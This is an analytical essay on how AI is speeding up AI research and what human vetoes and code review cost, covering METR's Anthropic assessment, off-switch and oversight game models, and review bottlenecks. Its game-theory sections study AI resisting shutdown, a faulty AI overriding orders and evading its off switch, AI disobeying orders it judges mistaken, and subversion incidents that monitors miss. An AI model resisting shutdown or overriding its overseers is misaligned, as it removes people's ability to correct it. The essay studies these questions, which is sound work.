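Faster steps don't necessarily add up to faster research, and researchers' own estimates aren't a reliable way to measure the overall gain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing the sample size, the wording of the questions and its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

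METR then tried to answer the question from inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on more than eleven weeks of access, from August 12 to October 29. The work involved the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

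METR's conclusion was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

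| How METR measured it | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Including unreleased models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, before the latest internal models, was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos instead of a lasting change of pace.

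METR says that faster growth in computing doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI adds another 0.8, for a total of 2. If the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace, and if it is 3 times, AI adds 1.6 times the old pace. All of these would be large benefits because they apply to the whole company's progress rather than to a single task.

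Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It described the redactions as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, since publishing such information could speed up the race that makes oversight harder. METR could still say where its findings depended on redacted material, and it shared its main conclusions about risk freely. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who fully trust its honesty may doubt its interpretation.

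METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which is important for judging how much of the research humans will continue to lead.

METR's access exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, while allowing that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because two is Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration.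 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### How much faster the researchers are working

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. In Cotra's simple model, progress comes from more training compute and better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the search for methods. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four with the same growth in compute, methods must contribute three, so the search for them has to go three times as fast. If methods had originally contributed twice as much as compute, the search would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

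Finding methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing, tripling the rate of progress in methods takes nine times the labour. She estimates that methods improve about 2 to 3 times as fast, which would take 4 to 9 times the labour. She then raises the labour estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic staff of a 12-fold speed-up. The match isn't strong support, since the model's assumptions are flexible and staff reports are the kind of evidence METR distrusts. If computing for experiments counted for twice as much as labour, tripling the rate would take 27 times the labour instead of nine.

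If the amount of research work grew ten-fold while people kept making the same number of decisions a day, each decision would steer ten times as much work. A bad choice of direction would then waste more work, and a good one would achieve more. Anthropic similarly argues that even if Claude never learned to choose directions well, people could spend most of their time on that small fraction of the work, and each of them would steer far more research than before.

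### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and, by its own measurements, met that goal. It defines an intern as a system that people can assign a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI says this researcher would still work under human supervision, but people lead the research much less when they supervise a system that picks the questions than when they assign the questions themselves.

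OpenAI's figures on the intern mostly measure activity. As The Rundown AI notes, the figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday measures how long agents run, and an agent can run for a day and produce nothing useful. The people in the comparison also include research support staff. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that available computing also grew substantially, so the agents' contribution is hard to separate from the effect of the added computing. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase more slowly than these numbers because research has many other bottlenecks.

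The kind of work the agents do is more informative than the amount. They mainly write code, run evaluations, fix infrastructure and monitor training runs, while researchers assign the tasks and step in when needed. OpenAI's charts of agents' success leave out uncertain outcomes, so they are limited as evidence about difficult research, where it may take months to learn whether a new idea was good. Success is much clearer when an agent fixes a crashed run.

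### Research without a clear answer

METR's evidence has a similar limit. Lorica notes that much of it involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. Epoch AI also worries that benchmarks in general leave out much of what makes research hard, such as running five projects at once with no clear test of success.

AECI is built from benchmarks, so the doubled pace on the index may correspond to a smaller or larger change in research ability. METR's redacted evidence may settle this, but outsiders can't tell.

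Epoch AI has proposed a more direct test, which is to choose tasks that people regularly do in their jobs, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. One of its writers tried this with his own job. The grading is subjective, but the test can cover work that no benchmark measures.

Subjective grading is a problem for Anthropic's figures too, since Claude judges both the automation index and the test of next steps. A Claude judge might favour suggestions from other Claude models. To check for bias, Anthropic ran the test on the 127 strong moments, and the judge sided with the researcher about 80 percent of the time, so favouritism can't fully explain the results. It could still have changed the verdict in some of the closer cases, and a human panel could regrade a random sample of them to show how many.

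Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. If so, some human control increases the benefit rather than reducing it, and L may be below zero for research that depends on such choices. Anthropic suggests that AI could eventually acquire this research taste too, as it did the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

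### Control is harder to count

The companies' figures show a large benefit from research that people still direct, but they don't measure how much control those people have. A task is rated AL4 whether the supervisor studied the result for an hour or approved it in ten seconds. Anthropic publishes separate figures on how it oversees its agents, though only about 50 of the agents' transcripts go to human reviewers each week.

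They don't measure how human control affects the pace of research either. That would require comparing the same research with more and with fewer human decisions, and METR could observe Anthropic only with the level of human direction it had. If the company is progressing at twice its old pace, less human direction might raise that to three times, or lower it to 1.5 times because more of the work would be wasted.

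*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes several measures that come closer. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people. It would probably rise as AI replaces labour, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips. Another is how researchers spend their time. If they move from writing code to checking it, they may be keeping up with the agents. But if total checking time stays flat while the agents' output grows ten times, each piece of work gets a tenth of the attention.

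The proposed measure closest to control is a count of subversion incidents, in which an AI works against the people in charge of it. But the count includes only the incidents that someone notices. If incidents rose from 100 to 200 while the number caught by monitors fell from 50 to 20, the company would appear safer. So a company would also need to estimate how many incidents its monitors miss, for example by staging some and seeing how many the monitors catch.

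*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, so they can monitor measures like its automation index. No published index covers how often people reject or redirect what agents propose, or whether the agents' later work changes as a result, but these evaluators could check both.

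## When a human veto costs nothing and when it costs a lot

A human veto is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs the good it blocks. It also works only if the AI doesn't bypass it, and a capable AI might find a way to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of both problems. It starts from the worry that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown because, as co-author Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

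### The off-switch game

The game has a human, an AI and one possible action. The action is worth U to the human, and doing nothing is worth 0. She knows U, but the AI knows only how likely each value of U is. The AI moves first and has three options. It can act without asking her, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. The AI's only goal is to maximize the value she gets.

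If she judges perfectly, she allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. A proposal is therefore worth max(U, 0), meaning U or 0, whichever is larger. This is never less than the value of acting or of switching off, whatever U turns out to be, so it can't be less on average either:

average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average U, 0)

Proposing an action is at least as good as the AI's best alternative, and it is better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

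Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Proposing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human blocks the harmful cases. The veto loses no value here and makes the AI's expected contribution seven times as large.

This works only if her decision depends on U. If the switch shut the AI down at random half the time, proposing would be worth 0.5 and the AI would do better to disable the switch. The AI accepts shutdown because her decision is evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that AIs are safer when they are appropriately uncertain about their objectives.

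### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Proposing is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1, the value of acting, as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 percent, so she is worth asking even if she is only slightly better than a coin toss.

If the AI is more reliable and the bad case has a probability of only 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and proposing is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the veto helps only if her error rate e is below about 2 percent. In the last row below, the probability is the same but the bad case is much worse.

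| Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Value of acting | Value of proposing if she errs 10% of the time | Veto pays while her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 1 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 1% | 20 | 9.7 | 8.89 | 2% |
| 1% | 500 | 4.9 | 8.41 | 34% |

The same reviewer adds a lot in the first row but removes about 8 percent of the benefit in the second, so the share lost to control (L) again rises as the AI improves. But more capable AIs will probably take on work where mistakes do more damage, and the third row shows that a veto can then be worth keeping even if the reviewer is fairly unreliable.

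In the second row, nearly all the loss comes from blocking good actions, as it did in the team-accuracy formula. A reviewer who never blocked a good action and caught only half of the bad ones would raise the value to 9.8, slightly above the 9.7 for acting. So when harm is rare and moderate, it makes sense to let actions go ahead unless the reviewer sees a definite problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes a veto more useful against disasters. In their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, a veto makes no sense. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't tell whether something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

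Each question also takes the human's time and makes the AI wait, which together reduce the value of proposing by c. Proposing is then worth 7 − 13e − c in the first case and 9.9 − 10.1e − c in the second. If the human judges perfectly (e = 0), asking is worthwhile as long as c is at most 6 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Designers could try to keep an AI asking by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the AI's incentive to defer, but too much uncertainty reduced the value the AI produced. The loss was steeper when the AI had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for agents that do open-ended work. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an AI dealing with an imperfectly rational human will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty about her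 preferences.

### An AI that always obeys

A stricter form of control would have the AI follow every order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that such an AI can do no better than the judgment of the person giving the orders. If she orders the second-best option, the AI carries it out.

An AI that treats a person's orders as evidence about her preferences can serve her better than one that always obeys. Suppose a traveller has always preferred cheap flights, but one day she accidentally orders the more expensive of two otherwise identical ones. An AI that had learned her preferences would book the cheaper one. Milli and colleagues proved that an AI with a correct model of the human never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the best possible AI obeys every order only if the human never errs. The more mistakes the human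 makes, the more the AI can eventually gain by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

A human veto restricts an AI less than a duty to obey does, because the AI can propose something the human would never have thought of, and she only has to recognise that it is good. If she can't recognise it, the AI is again limited by her understanding.

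The argument for disobedience also depends on the AI having the right model of what the person wants. Suppose the traveller avoids one airport because she finds its corridors hard to walk, but the AI's model includes only price and journey time. The AI will then treat her orders as mistakes and override them. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that AIs with features missing from their models disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. AIs with irrelevant extra features in their models obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. It is therefore safer for a designer to include too many possible human concerns than too few.

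Milli and colleagues also suggest a test in which the AI obeys for a trial period and checks whether each order makes sense under its model. If too many orders don't, the AI assumes its model is missing something and keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this AI did better than the version without the test when features were missing from its model, and eventually did just as well when none were. They conclude that AIs should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

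### When the AI's confidence is the mistake

All these calculations use the AI's own beliefs about U, and the AI may be wrong about them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug that such an AI accepts shutdown only as evidence about what people want. The case that it is a bug comes from Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. An incorrigible AI is one that resists correction.)

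In Carey's example, a risky action is worth +2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth +1. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign in the AI's reward function, so that the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI then takes the risky action whatever the human orders. The bug and the bad outcome coincide 5 percent of the time, which reduces the human's expected value by 2.5. This loss is more than she can gain on average from all the other cases, so she would do better not to use the AI.

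A shutdown command helps if the software forces the AI to stop, because the human can then order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. She gets 1 when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. The command doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, since the faulty AI expects to gain more by continuing.

But a faulty AI may be able to avoid situations where the command works. Carey considers giving the AI a large reward for shutting down, but then the AI would shut down even when nothing is wrong. Another option is to compensate it for exactly the reward it loses by stopping. This works if avoiding the command slightly reduces the AI's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that reward, for instance because the AI can use the button's parts for something else. Carey leaves the problem unsolved, but recommends a small, simple shutdown module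 whose code people can verify and which the AI has no incentive to remove.

He also shows how an AI could pass the trial period and still be dangerous. Suppose its model treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the AI sees her choose "the action" every time, predicts her perfectly and passes the test. When it starts acting alone, it always performs the bad one.

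Carey's argument changes how we should read the second row of the table. The veto there seems to cost 0.81, the difference between 9.7 and 8.89, but that figure relies on the AI's estimate that harm has a probability of 1 percent. Let q be the chance that the AI has misunderstood the situation and the action is certain to cost 20. In that case, acting yields −20, while proposing to a human who errs 10 percent of the time yields −2. Keeping the veto is worthwhile if

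18q > 0.81(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 4.3 percent. If the misunderstanding would cost 500 instead, the veto pays when q is above about 1 in 560.

An AI that knew q could include it in its calculation and would ask when it should. But a faulty AI may put q at zero, so people have to estimate q from other evidence, such as tests and past failures. The AI's view that a veto isn't worth having shouldn't decide whether people keep it. When an agent has a long record of safe work on a routine task and its mistakes are easy to fix, however, q may well be low enough that people should stop asking it to wait.

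### When the human and the AI know different things

The human in the original off-switch game has all the relevant information, but in practice an AI that has read a million lines of code has a lot of information that its supervisor lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives both the human and the AI private information.

In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion program is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

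| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields an average value of 1. If the AI runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the human keeps the same policy and the average rises to 1.75. In this example, even a perfectly rational human gets more value from an AI that sometimes acts without asking her.

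The AI could tell her which program it has. She could then choose correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without losing value if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if the human already knows everything it knows. But if the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask.

Between these extremes, extra information can make the AI ask the human less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI does best by always asking when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best average rises from 1 to 1.33, but the AI does best by running one type of program without asking. Letting the AI send more messages can also make it ask less, if the messages still can't convey everything it knows. A company therefore can't assume that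 giving its reviewers better tools will give its agents more reason to consult them.

Garber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how often this happens outside constructed examples. They also assume that the human and the AI want the same thing, interact only once and can ask questions without penalty. They say it could still be worrying for the AI to bypass the human, because the values in the table may leave out some of what she cares about. For instance, she may want a say over her own files, which the average of 1.75 does not include.

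### Learning when to ask

An agent usually makes many decisions in a row, and a person can't watch them all. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this with two choices at each step. The AI either plays (acts) or asks, and at the same moment the human either trusts or oversees. She can change the action or shut the AI down only if it asks and she oversees. If it plays, the action goes ahead even if she is watching. Her veto therefore depends on the AI asking, and the model is about an AI that cooperates in this way.

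The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which more autonomy for the AI can't hurt the human. The first is that the game is a "potential game", in which each side's value consists of a shared part and a private part that its own choices don't affect. So if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing, the shared part must have risen. The second is that the human's private part doesn't fall when the AI asks less. Neither part of her value then falls when the AI gains by making this switch, so she can't be worse off.

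These conditions assume most of what people would want to know about an AI. The simplest way to meet them is to give the AI and the human exactly the same reward, and then anything that benefits the AI obviously benefits her too. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as a specification for designers and also prove a weaker result for rewards that differ slightly. If each side's reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the AI can cost the human at most

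4κ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that each step gets relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so a small difference at each step could still do considerable harm over a long project.

The idea was tested in a grid world, where a fixed route to the goal ran through lava that wasn't there during the AI's original training. The reward deducted 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and for overseeing. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so she corrected the AI by picking a safe move at random. After further training, the AI reached the goal without touching lava, and the rate at which the AI asked and the human oversaw had fallen from about 50 percent to 28 percent. This is encouraging for human-led AI because the simulated human made the task safe even though she couldn't do it herself.

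A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools, such as a smart lock that should admit only certain guests. Overman and Bayati trained on 114 of the scenarios and tested on the other 30. The AI asked at 99.4 percent of the risky steps and 3.9 percent of the safe ones. The overseer stepped in at 99.8 percent of the risky steps and 2.7 percent of the safe ones.

But the "human" was a second language model, trained alongside the AI on the same reward. The researchers had decided in advance which steps were risky, and a step was always safe if the AI asked and the overseer stepped in. The experiment shows that two models can learn where to ask when the penalties are right. It doesn't test whether a person would notice the problem after the AI asked, or what happens when nobody has anticipated the risk.

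### Acting on predicted approval

If answering an AI's questions takes too much of a person's time, the AI could predict the answers instead. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes an AI that estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer usually isn't present, so one person can oversee many agents.

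An AI given the goal of winning at chess picks moves that win, while an approval-directed AI picks moves that its overseer would think are good. The approval-directed AI's decisions are therefore limited by the AI or the overseer, whichever is less able. Christiano thinks this limit is less severe than it looks, because the imagined overseer can have hours for each decision, powerful computers and many assistants. The overseer can also judge very small steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and the combined result can be far better than anything the overseer could plan alone.

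In return, Christiano expects milder mistakes. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would fix it. If an approval-directed AI's overseer rates actions carelessly, the AI just does careless work, and somebody notices.

The overseer's ratings have to reflect what is at stake. Christiano imagines an AI deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. The AI believes the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI drives. If the overseer would instead rate a collapse at −200 and waiting at 0.9, driving has an expected rating of about −1, so the AI waits.

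Christiano also wants the overseer to approve of the AI actually asking about some high-stakes decisions, even when it correctly predicts the answer. The AI will then ask in some cases where it is confident but wrong. This partly answers Carey's objection, but the AI still has to predict correctly that the overseer would want it to ask.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such predictions would be safe enough. As Christiano summarises the objection in a comment on Arbital, an AI might learn that people approve of actions that maximise some measure of value, but get that measure slightly wrong. It could then kill its users because doing so scores highest on the measure it has learned. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't approve of being killed. He thinks the right behaviour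 is surrounded by a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours, in which the AI asks what to do and doesn't manipulate anyone.

Carey, commenting on the same essay, points out a weakness in this reply. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 actions and badly overrates a harmful one. If it picks at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing that action, but if it always takes the action with the highest predicted approval, it will choose the harmful one every time the error puts it on top. A model of the overseer can therefore be accurate about almost every action and still fail. Christiano's reply is convincing about harms that anyone would recognise, but much less so about a technical decision in AI research whose danger the overseer might miss.

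Christiano had claimed that an AI which predicts a human's answers would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or if an AI that actually asked her would also have failed. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted this "so long as nothing goes wrong", but warned that the human might behave differently because she hasn't actually seen the last 99 questions. If an AI only simulates a researcher's approval of 99 steps of a project and then asks her about the hundredth, she may not know why that step is risky and may approve something she would have rejected if she had followed the project.

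## How human review limits speed, and whether competition removes it

A veto slows an AI down even if the human never uses it, because somebody has to review each proposal before it goes ahead. In the off-switch calculations, this delay was a small, fixed penalty. It matters much more in a long project, because it limits how much people can gain from a faster AI.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days without AI, and people have to do 20 of those days' work themselves, such as choosing the direction and checking the results. If an AI does the rest 100 times as fast, its 80 days shrink to 0.8 and the project takes 20.8 days. The AI is 100 times as fast as a person, but the project is only about 4.8 times as fast. In general, if people must do a share h of the work and AI speeds up the rest s times,

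total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| How much AI speeds up its part (s) | People do 20% | People do 5% | People do 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| Without limit | 5 | 20 | 100 |

If an AI that works s times as fast as people could do their part equally well at that speed, removing the people would make the whole project s times as fast. The share of the benefit lost to control is then L = 1 − (speed-up with people involved / s). When people keep 5 percent of the work, L is about 5 percent if the AI is twice as fast as they are, and 83 percent if it is 100 times as fast. Keeping the same share of work for people therefore loses much more of the benefit as AI gets faster. This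 assumes that people only add delay, and the real loss is smaller while they still catch mistakes.

If people do 20 percent of the work and the AI speeds up the rest by a factor of 100 (s = 100), doubling the AI's speed raises the overall speedup only from 4.8 to 4.9. Helping people do their part twice as fast would instead raise it to 9.3. A company in this position should therefore work on better tools for reviewers rather than faster agents.

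Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to its own organisation and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. That could be true with people doing anything up to half of the work, so the estimate doesn't establish how close the company is to its ceiling.

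### Four hundred changes and twenty reviewers

Agents can start other work while they wait for a person to review what they've finished, so unreviewed work piles up. Suppose a company's agents make 400 changes to its code every day, and each of its 20 reviewers can properly read 10 a day. The reviewers read 200, and the other 200 either wait or go ahead unread. If they wait, each day of work adds a day of reviewing to the backlog. After 20 working days, 4,000 changes are waiting, and reviewers who take them in order need another 20 days to reach the newest one.

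To compare the options, suppose that 20 of the 400 changes contain a serious fault. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 60 percent of faults with enough time and 35 percent when reading twice as fast, and that an AI can identify a riskier half of the changes containing 80 percent of the faults.

| Response | Faults caught per day | Faults released per day | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agents to 200 changes | 6 | 4 | People read everything properly, but half the output is lost |
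| Hire 20 more reviewers | 12 | 8 | Little changes if the new reviewers are as good |
| Read all 400 in half the time each | 7 | 13 | A person approves every change but understands less of it |
| Read a random 200 | 6 | 14 | Nobody reads half of the changes |
| Read the 200 that an AI thinks riskiest | About 10 | About 10 | The AI chooses what people see |

Hiring more reviewers lets people keep the most control, but the company has to hire again each time its agents double their output, and a new reviewer may take months to learn the code.

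Reading everything in half the time catches more faults than reading a random half properly, as long as the catch rate falls by less than half. Here it falls from 60% to 35%, so quick reading catches one more fault a day. That number alone is not enough to choose between them, because reviewers who read a random sample properly can also estimate how many faults are in the part they didn't read, while those who skim and approve all 400 items have little idea what they missed.

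Letting an AI choose which changes people read works best among the options that need no extra staff, but it brings back the risk that the AI sorts changes badly or withholds some. If reviewers used 20 of their 200 readings to audit a random sample of the changes the AI considered safe, they would catch about one fewer fault a day.

### A company that doubled its output

One software company has tried nearly all of these responses at once. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, and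 attribute a factor of about 1.46 to each developer's own use of it. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
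| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Although the percentages fell, people did more reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and roughly 211 of the 310, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

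The visible damage to code quality was small. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. However, engineers reverse a change only if someone notices a fault fairly soon, and these measures miss code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Human review may also have been less thorough than the 89 percent suggests, since about half of all pull requests were already being approved without a comment.

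The more worrying result for control is that the company's measure of success captured none of this. Merged pull requests doubled, as planned, but the count would have been the same if nobody had read them. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how deeply, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. They also think other companies may gain less, because this one was unusually well placed, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories.

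### More code than software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the same bottleneck across more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. After adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases of finished software.

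The comparison between commits and releases is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. If we exclude them, the rise in commits is 140 percent instead of 180, which is still far more than the 30 percent rise in releases.

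Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production chain in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more AI output is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight (a simplification), one stage looks like this:

output = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is the human effort at this one, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21 percent, and even making X infinite raises it by only 26 percent. Doubling both X and H doubles output. This fits Eastwood's advice to move staff from writing code to the later stages and to use AI to speed up approvals.

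Review is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also be putting more changes into each release, or writing a lot of code that isn't worth releasing. The researchers also found more new apps in the app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps, which review doesn't explain. There is good evidence that software output hasn't grown as much as coding speed, but weaker evidence that human approval is the reason.

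### Can AI do the reviewing?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some software developers see human review as the obstacle to the productivity expected from AI, while others want people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has taken the first view furthest by instructing its agents that humans must not review code.

Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change before it can merge. The company reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that the AI would have caught roughly a third of them, all of which its engineers had missed. If the reviewers in the queue example catch 60 percent of faults and an AI catches a third of the remainder, together they catch 73 percent.

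But this is a reason to add an AI reviewer, and only weak support for removing the human. The analysis covered only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show how often the AI would have missed bugs that people caught. Anthropic's account also leaves out the AI's false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all the bugs.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have made a more careful case for using both people and AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and took its most common answer. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that answer. If confidence was 62 percent or lower, people decided instead, by majority vote.

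| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| Same, but people also saw evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and a majority vote of people was right 71.3 percent of the time. With the AI's evidence, people reached 84.5 percent. The best arrangement therefore made about 30 percent fewer errors overall than the AI alone, with people reviewing only 15 percent of the sentences. The saving in human work is smaller than that 15 percent suggests, because each sentence needed several people. At the first experiment's rate of 5.5 ratings per sentence, 280 sentences take about 1,500 ratings. The researchers also chose a threshold that worked well on these same sentences, which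 slightly inflates the result.

Quotations and search results improved people's answers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, but showing the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence made people copy its mistakes. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing everything, including the verdict, made their answers worse than when they worked alone. These raters still improved on the AI when they decided the uncertain cases.

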